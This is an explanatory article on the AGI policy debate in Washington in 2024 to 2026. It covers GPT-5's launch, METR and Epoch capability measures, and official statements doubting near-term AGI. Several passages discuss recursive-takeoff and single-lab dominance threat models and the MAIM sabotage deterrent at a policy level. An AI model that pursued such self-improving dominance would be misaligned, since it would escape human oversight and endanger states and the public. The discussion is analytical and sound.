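# GPT-5, the AI bubble debate and national security doubts about near-term AGI, 2025–2026

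## AGI in Washington before August 2025

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it. In late 2024 and early 2025, a senator and the head of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, both said AGI might arrive within a few years, soon enough for present security policy to take account of it. A congressional commission urged Congress to fund a race to build AGI but gave no date for its arrival. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people had expected to be a large step towards AGI, and a good number of them were disappointed. Talk was also growing of an AI bubble, meaning that AI valuations and spending exceed what future revenue can justify. Officials, foreign-policy writers and commentators in Washington cited both GPT-5 and the bubble as reasons to stop planning around AGI arriving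 soon.

Whether the skeptics of near-term AGI changed anything depends partly on what they were arguing against. By the summer of 2025, the idea that AGI was near was widely discussed in Washington but had much less influence on decisions there.

### The vocabulary

People who forecast AGI often mean different things by it. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) gave the Senate OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points to a purely commercial definition in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, under which AGI is reached when AI can generate $100 billion in profits. A system could meet one definition without meeting the other, so the meaning of a forecast like "AGI in three years" depends on which definition the forecaster uses.

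Superintelligence is a stronger idea than AGI. It means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Some forecasters expect it to follow AGI quickly through a takeoff, a rapid rise in capability in which an AI system does research that produces a better system, which then does the next round of research faster. If that happened, a lead of a few months could grow into one that no rival could close. This is why some people in security policy treat AGI, unlike ordinary software, as a race with a finish line.

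The main reason for expecting AGI soon is scaling, which means improving models by using more computing power. Developers can use more in initial training, when a model learns patterns from an enormous body of text. They can use more in the reinforcement learning that follows, when the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Or they can let the finished model work through more intermediate steps before it answers, which takes extra computing power for every question. People arguing about whether AI has "hit a wall" often overlook that poor returns from one form of scaling do not establish poor returns from the others.

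US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips, chiefly to China. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an edition annotated by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Janet Egan writes that the Biden administration relied heavily on such controls to protect the American lead. They culminated in a January 2025 framework that would have governed access to computing power worldwide, but President Trump rescinded it. The value of these controls depends partly on when AGI is expected. Every chip withheld from China now may matter if AGI is three years away, but if it is thirty years away, China has time to build its own chips and American firms lose sales in the meantime.

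### Senators, commissioners and a phone call

On 17 September 2024 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from former AI company insiders (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat in the chair, said AGI was "very far from science fiction" and relayed a forecast at the short end of the range, saying that "one to three years has been the latest prediction" before the committee. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, testified that many people inside the leading companies thought they might reach AGI in 10 or 20 years, and that some believed it could be one to three years away. She did not know how long there was to prepare. Saunders, who had spent three years at OpenAI, called AGI plausible in as little as three years.

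At the hearing, Saunders warned that foreign adversaries would want to steal AGI, and said that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and taken its most advanced models. The short timeline added urgency to the measures proposed, but their sponsors would have defended them without it. Blumenthal wanted licensing, an independent oversight body, watermarking and liability. Toner wanted transparency rules, outside audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, which she said would help whether or not powerful systems came soon.

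Two months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made a proposal that did depend on AGI. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of economic relations with China, and all twelve commissioners voted for the report. They specifically asked for broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX rating" for items in the AI supply chain. DX is the top priority rating in defence procurement, and it obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

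The recommendation left unclear whether the programme was supposed to build AGI or superintelligence. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which describes AGI, but added that these systems would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which describes superintelligence. The recommendation also did not include a date. On the day of publication, a freelance journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter complained that the commissioners were calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". The commissioners had no power to start one. Axios (2025) was still interviewing two of them about the idea the following February, and described Washington as keen to outcompete China but inclined to a light touch with the AI industry.

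Days before the inauguration of January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Trump in a 25-minute phone call that the industry would achieve AGI during his administration, which would mean by January 2029. He also told Trump that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centres and reach AGI before China. Three people familiar with the call described it in a New York Times story that The Japan Times (2025) carried. Altman was making a sales pitch, and the account does not establish what Trump thought of the forecast.

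By these accounts, Altman was more guarded in public than with the president-elect. TIME quoted him as thinking that AGI would "probably" come in Trump's term and that "AGI" had become "a very sloppy term". *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he went online on inauguration day to quell rumours that OpenAI already had AGI. These statements are consistent, since a company can lack AGI today and expect it in four years.

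### An argument against the race, from people who expected superintelligence

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then chief executive of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper opposing a government-backed Manhattan Project for AGI. According to Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, they argued that a state would try to stop a rival from building something that could dominate or destroy it. A crash programme in the name of security would therefore provoke hostility and make everyone less secure.

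In place of a Manhattan Project for AGI, "Superintelligence Strategy" described a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which any state that aggressively seeks sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper paired this deterrent with two other policies. Nonproliferation was meant to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and competitiveness was meant to keep the United States strong without racing for dominance.

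It would be easy to file the paper with the skeptics because it rejects the Commission's main idea. That would be a mistake. Sabotage of a foreign data centre is a grave act, and a government would contemplate it only if it believed that the project inside might work, and fairly soon. MAIM needs superintelligence to be a live prospect at least as much as the Manhattan Project does. The three men and the Commission disagreed about what to do, and shared the premise that security policy should prepare for such systems. (Schmidt's emphasis had shifted by August 2025, when he co-wrote an essay that favoured adopting existing AI over chasing AGI.)

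### The AI Action Plan leaves the word out

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July under the names of Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, does not use the words "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence" in its body text. It proposes neither a Manhattan Project nor a DX rating. The plan describes a race from its first sentence, but the goal is to have the largest AI "ecosystem", set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

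Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio said the main obstacle was "limited and slow adoption" of AI, particularly in large, established organisations. They wanted to speed up what economists and strategists call diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use across firms, agencies and armed forces. Much of the document follows from that diagnosis, including a push to get AI tools into the Defense Department and a plan to export American hardware, models and software to allies. Sam Howell of CNAS saw the same emphasis in the passages on workers, noting that the Biden administration had concentrated on training people to build frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the best capability of the day), while Trump's was turning to people who would use them. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the plan's focus was "decidedly on near-term, actionable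 policies".

But other parts of the plan would suit a reader who expects AGI. The White House wanted the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to evaluate frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which it thought might appear "in the near future". It wanted intelligence on foreign frontier projects, and data centres for military use that could withstand the most capable state attackers, partly because of "the vastly expanded capabilities AI systems could have in the future". It also called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, with location checks on the chips. People who expected AGI by 2029 and people who thought it a fantasy could both have supported the plan. The White House may have left out the term AGI for that reason, but the omission could as easily reflect doubt about AGI, or indifference to a term that Altman himself found sloppy.

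The plan came out about two weeks before GPT-5, so disappointment with that model cannot explain why the plan left out AGI.

### Doubts older than GPT-5

In this debate, a security skeptic is an official or analyst who thinks security policy should not be built on the expectation of near-term AGI, whatever they think of AI's long-run importance. O'Shaughnessy (2023) set out most of the skeptics' case in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, published in September 2023 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank.

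Matt O'Shaughnessy argued that the urgency about superintelligence came from extrapolating one recent trend, in which more data and computing power had produced better systems. Many earlier trends in machine learning had stopped, he wrote, and this one might run out of high-quality text or of money, "especially if current investor exuberance over generative AI dissipates". Even if it continued, models might still invent facts and fail in unfamiliar situations without a new scientific idea, which spending could not guarantee. The Biden administration was weighing the benefit of slowing China's technology against the risk of inflaming a great-power conflict, and he feared that a belief in imminent superintelligence could tip it towards more extreme chip restrictions than the evidence warranted.

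O'Shaughnessy's doubt that companies could keep adding hundreds of millions of dollars to their training budgets now looks mistaken. Within a year and a half, as Nolan notes, the Trump administration had announced a $500 billion investment in AI infrastructure called Stargate. His point about chip controls holds up better because it is conditional. If a costly policy makes sense only on the assumption that superintelligence is near, someone should check that assumption. His aims differed somewhat from those of the later security skeptics. He wanted attention for privacy, labour and civil rights, and he regretted that talk of superintelligence was moving AI into closed security forums at all.

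Researchers had doubts too. In a critique from before GPT-5, the AI Now Institute cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society. Of nearly five hundred respondents, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The society published the survey about two months after Altman's call with Trump. The result is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because someone can think that scaling alone will fail and still expect a new method to succeed in five years.

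### How a turning point would show itself

The skeptics of August 2025 already had an argument to draw on, and the government they addressed had already published a strategy that left out AGI. Anyone claiming that GPT-5 and talk of a bubble changed policy would need to show a difference from that starting point. The difference could appear in what officials said, in decisions they would not otherwise have made, and in what institutions were still doing a year later.

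Officials' statements are the easiest to check because they are public and dated. But saying on a podcast that AGI is distant changes nothing until somebody signs, funds or cancels something.

Budgets, offices and statutes change more slowly than news coverage, but they are more revealing because they last longer. If Congress passed a law like Senator Mike Rounds's bill for a Pentagon committee on AGI, officials would have to carry it out regardless of what they had thought of GPT-5. A year is also long enough for new models to come out and show whether the skeptics' gains lasted as AI improved.

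Policy decisions are the hardest to link to GPT-5's reception, because nobody can observe what the same officials would have done if the model had been a triumph. In the week after GPT-5 came out, Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The administration had made the main choice before the release. According to CSET, it blocked the Nvidia chip in question, the H20, in April and reversed itself in July. The revenue was also a sufficient motive for the deal, whether or not officials thought AGI was further away. Inaction is just as hard to interpret, since the Manhattan Project for AGI did not get under way after August 2025, but the White House had already left it out of its plan in July.

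Good evidence of an effect on decisions would be someone changing course after August 2025, with a record from the time that gives slower AI progress as the reason and no other motive strong enough to explain the change. Such records are rare because officials seldom write down the options they rejected, and in national security they often classify what they do write. Officials also have a strong incentive to use a fashionable argument to justify a decision they have already made on other grounds, so even one who cites GPT-5 by name may not be giving the actual reason.

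## What GPT-5 was, and whether it showed a slowdown

People who cited GPT-5 as a reason to stop planning for AGI could mean that OpenAI had botched the launch, that the model was only slightly better than its predecessor, or that AI progress had stalled. A stall would be a reason to rethink security policy, but a botched launch would not, and a small improvement would matter only as part of a trend. In August 2025 people often confused these claims, partly because the launch went so badly.

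### The launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Shortly before, Sam Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from Star Wars. In *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, Gary Marcus (2025) noted that the post drew almost six million views and that the rebels eventually blow up the Death Star. Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise poorly. On the launch livestream, Altman compared GPT-3 to a high-school student and GPT-4o to a college student, and said using GPT-5 was like talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything".

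GPT-5 included a fast model for everyday questions, a slower "Thinking" model that worked through intermediate steps, and a more expensive "Pro" model. In the automatic setting, a router (software that sorts incoming questions) chose which model answered. The router was broken at launch, according to *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, an issue of the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer. A faulty router can send a hard question to the fast model, and the user then judges GPT-5 by that model's answer.

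OpenAI had also set tight usage limits, changed the chatbot's personality and withdrawn older models, including GPT-4o, whose flattering manner many users liked. About 3,000 people petitioned for the return of an older model. OpenAI restored GPT-4o and the menu that let users pick a model. The launch charts were misleading, and Marcus complained of "vibe-coded graphs", meaning AI-generated graphs that no one had checked. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things".

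By the end of the first night, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket had cut OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August from 75 percent to 14 percent within an hour. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that use of OpenAI's models rose sharply after the release. The launch damaged OpenAI's reputation, but a broken router and a missing personality are product failures, and very weak evidence of how capable the best version of the model was.

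### The case for a slowdown

Marcus had a better argument for a slowdown than the launch itself. He argued that GPT-3 had seemed a radical advance on GPT-2, and GPT-4 on GPT-3, whereas GPT-5 was "barely better than last month's flavor of the month", meaning Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, GPT-5 scored 9.9 percent, against about 16 percent for Grok 4. GPT-5 also still lost track of the rules of chess, garbled the parts of objects in pictures, and made things up.

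He thought these failures had a common cause, distribution shift, in which a network does well on cases that resemble its training examples but badly on others. In the week of the launch, researchers at Arizona State University reported that the step-by-step reasoning of language models was "a brittle mirage" outside the range of their training data. If so, more training of the same kind will extend that range without removing the limit. Marcus added that many companies had by then tried to build a model worthy of the name GPT-5, and all had run into the same problems. This is the most serious part of his case because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's competence. He concluded that "pure scaling" was not the path to AGI and that the field should combine neural networks with explicit symbols and models of the world. In September he made the argument in an essay for the New York Times.

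His claim was narrower than many readers took it to be. He allowed that GPT-5 might be "a moderate quantitative improvement", and described the field as making "real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others". Someone who accepts all of this can still expect AI to become much better at writing software or breaking into computer networks within a couple of years. The ARC-AGI-2 result is also weaker evidence of a slowdown than it seems. Grok 4 was only a month old, so its higher score shows that OpenAI had lost its lead on one test, but is not evidence against progress in the field.

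The Financial Times asked in mid-August whether AI was "hitting a wall". In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, said people had expected "to discover something totally new" and hadn't got it. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, said GPT-5 stood out mainly for its cost and speed and was consistently middling across his team's tasks. He thought AI companies were coming to accept that their business was infrastructure for products. The article also quoted Altman saying chatbots were "not going to get much better", though in the same remarks he said the underlying models were "still getting better at a rapid rate".

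Both halves of Altman's remark can be true. Chatbots' answers to simple requests, such as a recipe or a polite email, were already nearly as good as they could be, so a more capable model could improve them only slightly. That could explain why ordinary users felt a plateau while programmers did not. It also means that chatbot users' disappointment is a poor measure of progress towards AGI. Kapoor's point about products describes the business fairly, but a company can sell cheap models to the public while building expensive ones.

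The most careful evidence on the skeptical side came from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. For its *Research Update* (2025), published five days after the launch, researchers gave an AI agent 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects, which had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' automatic tests 38 percent of the time, plus or minus 19 points. The researchers then read 15 of the submissions and judged that the projects could not have accepted any of them unchanged. Even the four that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had too little documentation or were badly formatted. The researchers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of those four.

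Many AI benchmarks use this kind of automatic test, so high scores may overstate how useful the models are. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) also cites a randomised trial in which experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use AI tools, though they believed the tools sped them up. But the agent in the August study ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February, in a basic setup and on projects with unusually strict standards, so the results are not direct evidence about GPT-5. The study also measured capability at one moment, whereas a slowdown is a change in the rate of improvement. If every model's scores overstate its usefulness by a similar factor, the trend in the scores is still informative. METR left open whether agents were improving at tidiness and documentation as fast as at passing tests, but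 guessed that they might be, with a lag.

### How the two measures work

Distinguishing a small improvement from a halt in progress requires a measure that covers several years of models. Most benchmarks don't cover that long a period, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100 percent. The two best attempts at such a measure are METR's 50% time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI).

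The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and finds out how long skilled people take over each. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure, METR runs each model about eight times on every task and then fits a curve to the results:

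p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and a and b are chosen to best fit the curve to that model's results. The chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which happens when a = b·log t.

A two-hour horizon therefore means that the model has even odds of completing tasks like METR's that take a skilled person two hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for two hours or that it can do any two-hour job. The scale is weakest for the longest tasks. In the collection METR adopted in January 2026, 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

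Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, builds the ECI from more than 50 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, sets out a way of placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different papers. In the version that Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

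score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α controls how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Epoch estimates all three together from the published results. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. On the original ARC-AGI puzzles, for instance, Epoch expects 25 percent from a model with an ECI of 140, 48 percent at 145 and 72 percent at 150. Because the benchmarks overlap, a model from 2023 and one from 2025 can share a scale even if they never took the same test.

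The numbers on that scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so GPT-5's score is meaningful only relative to other models' scores. Equal differences in score are meant to represent equal gains. When Epoch launched the index, it found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The index inherits the faults of its benchmarks, including that some developers train their models for the tests. It would not have detected the untidy code that METR's reviewers rejected.

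### GPT-5 against o3 and GPT-4

The natural comparison for judging GPT-5 as a small step is o3, the OpenAI reasoning model released on 16 April 2025, 113 days earlier. For judging it as a whole generation, the natural comparison is GPT-4, released in March 2023. The figures below include METR's values on two sets of tasks because the older set is closest to what readers had in August 2025.

| Model | Released | ECI, from Epoch AI | 50% time horizon, older tasks, from METR | 50% time horizon, January 2026 tasks, from METR |
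|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |

GPT-5 scored 2.9 ECI points above o3 and Grok 4, which were tied, and it led the index for 61 days. It came out 113 days after o3, so the gain works out to about 9 points a year, close to the average of about 10 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The step from o1 (OpenAI's reasoning model of December 2024) to o3 was faster, at about 13 points a year, but each of these scores is uncertain by several points, so the difference may be noise.

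On the tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon rose from 121 minutes for o3 to 214 for GPT-5, a factor of 1.77 in the 113 days between their releases. Growth at that rate doubles the horizon every 137 days. METR's 95 percent intervals are wide and overlap, running from 74 to 201 minutes for o3 and from 117 to 480 for GPT-5. Because both models faced the same tasks, the difference between them is probably more certain than the separate intervals suggest, but one pair of models is still weak evidence for a growth rate.

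Readers in August 2025 saw a smaller gain. *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, relayed the figures then in circulation from METR's report on GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. The increase from o3 to GPT-5 works out at a doubling every 197 days. METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months, or 196 days, so on the evidence of the time GPT-5 was almost exactly on the long-run trend.

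Skeptics could still find some support in these numbers. For models released since 2024, METR's doubling time was shorter, 109 days on the older tasks and 89 on the newer ones, and GPT-5's gain over o3 fell short of that pace on both. The 80 percent horizon, the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time, had also grown less, from 20 minutes to 25. One LessWrong commenter took this as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid takeoff, which had that horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. So in August 2025 it was reasonable to argue that progress had slowed to its long-term rate and that the fastest forecasts looked wrong. But the long-term rate was still a doubling every seven months, which is far from a halt. METR thought that summer that progress might recently have been faster than that.

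GPT-5 was a large improvement over GPT-4 on every measure. It scored 24 ECI points higher, and its time horizon was 61 times as long on METR's newer tasks and 26 times as long on the older ones. Epoch AI put the increase on the older tasks at 25 times and compared it with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which had multiplied the horizon by 36. The horizon doubled roughly every 190 to 200 days in both cases. The more recent increase was smaller because GPT-5 came less than two and a half years after GPT-4, while GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3.

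GPT-5 felt so unlike GPT-4 mostly because people had already received the improvement in instalments. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days, while the median lead among the 17 models that later held the top spot, up to June 2026, was about seven weeks. Users who met GPT-4o, then o1, then o3 saw each gain separately, so they credited GPT-5 only with its improvement over o3. Dean Ball, who had just left a post at the White House, judged the jump from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to o3 in April 2025 larger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The index doesn't score GPT-3, so it can't be used to measure the earlier jump, but it shows a rise of nearly 20 points in the year between GPT-4 Turbo and o3.

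### A model that did not test scaling

The name GPT-5 also suggested a much bigger model, because OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more computing power to train each whole-number generation than the last. People reasonably assumed it had done so again. If it had, a gain of 2.9 points over o3 would have suggested that scaling was producing smaller improvements.

OpenAI almost certainly did not train GPT-5 with a hundred times as much computing power as GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 took less computing power to train than even GPT-4.5, the large model OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch estimates that training took about 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations for GPT-5, a figure it marks as speculative, and 3.8 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5. By those estimates, GPT-5 used about a sixth as much as GPT-4.5 and only three times as much as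 GPT-4. Another hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have required about 2 × 10^27 operations, some thirty times what OpenAI seems to have used.

Epoch explains the choice by a change in where extra computing power helped most. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times more on initial training than on the training that follows it. They then found ways to teach models to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which made the later stage much more productive. Epoch estimates, very roughly, that the new methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the initial training. In its illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of initial training and $2 million of later training could now be matched with $20 million of initial training and the same $2 million of later training.

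OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it didn't have enough training data or enough spare computing power for experiments, and that it was short of time because Anthropic was ahead on coding and customers were waiting for something called GPT-5. Altman similarly said that OpenAI was short of chips. He said it could have made "another giant model" that many people would want to use, but couldn't have served it to them, so it optimised for the cost of running the model.

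This weakens Marcus's use of GPT-5 to judge scaling, since the model did not test larger initial training. GPT-4.5 would have been better evidence for him. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably began it as an attempt at GPT-5. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, while o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier, scored 142.7. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, and regarded that as "a big disaster". So there is decent evidence that larger initial training, on its own, had become a poor way to spend money by early 2025. But it still brought some improvement, since GPT-4.5 scored about eight points higher than the latest version of GPT-4o, which also did not use the new reasoning methods.

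The evidence shows developers moving from one form of scaling to another. Epoch expected the easy gains from the new form, reinforcement learning, to run out within about a year, because it would by then use so much computing power that developers could no longer expand it faster than their total budgets. It guessed that OpenAI would then return to larger training runs, and that the next flagship would use more computing power than GPT-4.5. It also pointed out that the final training run accounts for only part of the computing power used to develop a model. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more computing power to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and its research computing budget was heading from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. This spending indicates that OpenAI had not given up on scaling, though that decision could still have been a mistake.

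Transformer blamed the name for most of the confusion, and suggested that OpenAI would have avoided it by calling o3 "GPT-5". Marcus, who had a similar complaint, had expected OpenAI to save the name for something remarkable, and said this was the prediction he had got most deeply wrong.

### The models that followed

For three months after the launch, the claim of a stall looked stronger than it had in August. GPT-5 Pro, which Epoch scored on its October release, reached only 150.5 on the ECI, and GPT-5.1 scored 149.8 in November, no better than GPT-5. METR's results showed more progress. In November, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 minutes to nearly six hours, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. METR described the improvement over GPT-5 as on-trend.

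The index then rose again, to 153.4 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November and 153.8 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.5 scored 158.6 in April 2026, and its more expensive Pro version scored 161.3. OpenAI's standard versions gained 8.6 points in the 259 days after GPT-5, or about 12 a year, slightly faster than the average between GPT-4 and GPT-5. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) found that the best models had nearly exhausted even the enlarged set of tasks. Claude Mythos Preview's results that spring were at the limit of what METR could measure.

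These later scores rule out a stall in what benchmarks measure. They don't refute Marcus's argument about distribution shift, since a model can improve on every index and still fail in unfamiliar situations, and they don't establish that AGI is close. It also remains true that OpenAI botched the launch and that GPT-5 was a modest step up from o3.

Nobody in Washington had the later scores in August 2025, but METR's figures for GPT-5 were already public, and the long gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was known. Few people seem to have considered either. Mowshowitz quotes Dave Kasten, whose acquaintances treat him as their "AI policy friend", as saying that "tons of people who barely use AI" had asked him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure, though Kasten himself didn't think it was.

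## White House officials dismiss imminent AGI, and chip exports to China

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, was the White House's special adviser for AI and crypto, as Axios noted in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. His name was also on the AI Action Plan published in July. By "Doomers" he meant people who had predicted a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave every rival behind and become a "godlike superintelligence".

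Sacks thought the AI market already contradicted the Doomers. The leading models were clustering around similar benchmark scores, and companies kept leapfrogging one another with new versions. The models were also specialising in personality, modes, coding and maths, whereas the Doomers expected one model to become all-knowing. "Oppenheimer has left the building," he wrote. He called the situation "Goldilocks", with five American companies competing hard and nobody in control of everything.

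The post referred to "the latest releases" without naming GPT-5, and it did not mention chips or export controls. People in Washington still read it as the White House's position on AGI, and within days the Financial Times connected that position to the administration's chip policy.

### Clustering, leapfrogging and specialisation

Clustering was a fair description of the summer of 2025, when GPT-5 led its nearest rivals only narrowly on Epoch's index. It's less clear which companies were in the cluster. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, listed eight American companies doing frontier work and could not tell which five Sacks meant. Clustering also doesn't show how soon AGI will arrive, since that depends on how fast the companies are all moving, and five companies could stay level with one another until the year they all built it.

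Benchmark rankings also cover only released models. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI by all reports had stronger models internally, and that a company with an exceptional model for coding and research might prefer not to release it, because rivals could use it or learn from it. If a takeoff began inside one company, outsiders might find out late. Nothing suggests that one had begun in August 2025, but similar scores among released models are weaker evidence against a takeoff than Sacks assumed.

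Sacks's best argument was that AI companies kept leapfrogging one another, which he said "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". If one company's AI had been improving itself faster than anyone could follow, the lead would have stopped changing hands. His inference is sound, but it shows only that no such takeoff was under way.

But hardly anyone had claimed that a takeoff was already under way in 2025. The forecast that Blumenthal had relayed ran until 2027, and Altman's until January 2029. Someone who expected a takeoff in 2028 and someone who expected none would both have predicted leapfrogging in 2025, so it gives neither much reason to change their mind.

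Leapfrogging is better evidence about the size of a future lead. When rivals catch up within months, ideas and techniques must be spreading quickly, and a company that did enter a takeoff might have others close behind. That supports the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, whom Sacks quoted as expecting a balance of power between many combinations of people and AI rather than the "single dominant AGI" others expected. But leapfrogging doesn't make AGI more distant. A defence official who expected five companies to reach AGI within a few months of one another would have at least as much to plan for as one who expected a single winner.

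Sacks's point about specialisation is the weakest of the three. He treated it as a sign that takeoff had not happened, but specialising in coding could as easily be a step towards takeoff. A chatbot's personality and modes are product choices, but AI research consists largely of coding and maths, so a company that concentrates on coding is improving the skill a takeoff would need most.

Further down, he addressed AGI more directly, writing that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. People had to give them context, prompt them heavily, check the output and repeat the process before a business got anything useful, he argued, so predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself". This was hard to dispute as a description of August 2025, when METR's reviewers were finding that none of the code they examined was ready to use. A system that needs a person at every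 step doesn't match people at most cognitive work. But the amount of work that models could do without help had been growing for six years, and Sacks gave no reason to expect that growth to stop.

He did hedge. "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change," he wrote, and he repeated near the end that there was no guarantee. On that second occasion the danger he had in mind was a market that shrinks to a few companies once the investment boom ends. His worst case was an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship. So the hedge was mostly about concentration, and he said little about what would happen if the models became much more capable. (The same fear of concentrated power would be a reason to oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI, though Sacks didn't bring that up.)

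### "Effectively proven wrong"

Sriram Krishnan, another White House official who worked on AI, went further in the weeks after GPT-5 came out, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

Whether Krishnan was right depends on what "imminent" means. If it means within a few months, GPT-5 was decent evidence for his view, since a company on the verge of AGI would probably have had something more impressive to sell. Mowshowitz, who disagreed with Krishnan, was willing to concede the point for periods of up to about a year. But governments need several years to build secure data centres, pass laws or change how an army buys software, and a single model can't prove much about a period that long. A forecast of AGI in 2028 implies only that models in 2025 should be partway there. GPT-5 was roughly on the long-run trend, so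 it should have changed such a forecast only slightly. Krishnan would have had a better case if he had said that the shortest timelines now looked unlikely.

Tyler Cowen, an economist whose commentary on AI is widely read, endorsed Sacks. He reproduced the post in *David Sacks is correct*, on the blog Marginal Revolution, and called the replies to it "rather unconvincing". Cowen was pleased with GPT-5, but thought it was evidence against the more extreme scenarios, both utopian and destructive. Someone could therefore side with Sacks without believing that AI had stalled, and Sacks himself had praised "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance".

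For the same reason, Dean Ball was addressing slowdown claims in general, not really answering Sacks, when he wrote that people who inferred a slowdown from GPT-5 were "fooling themselves". The two men could agree that progress was fast and still disagree about whether it led to a takeoff.

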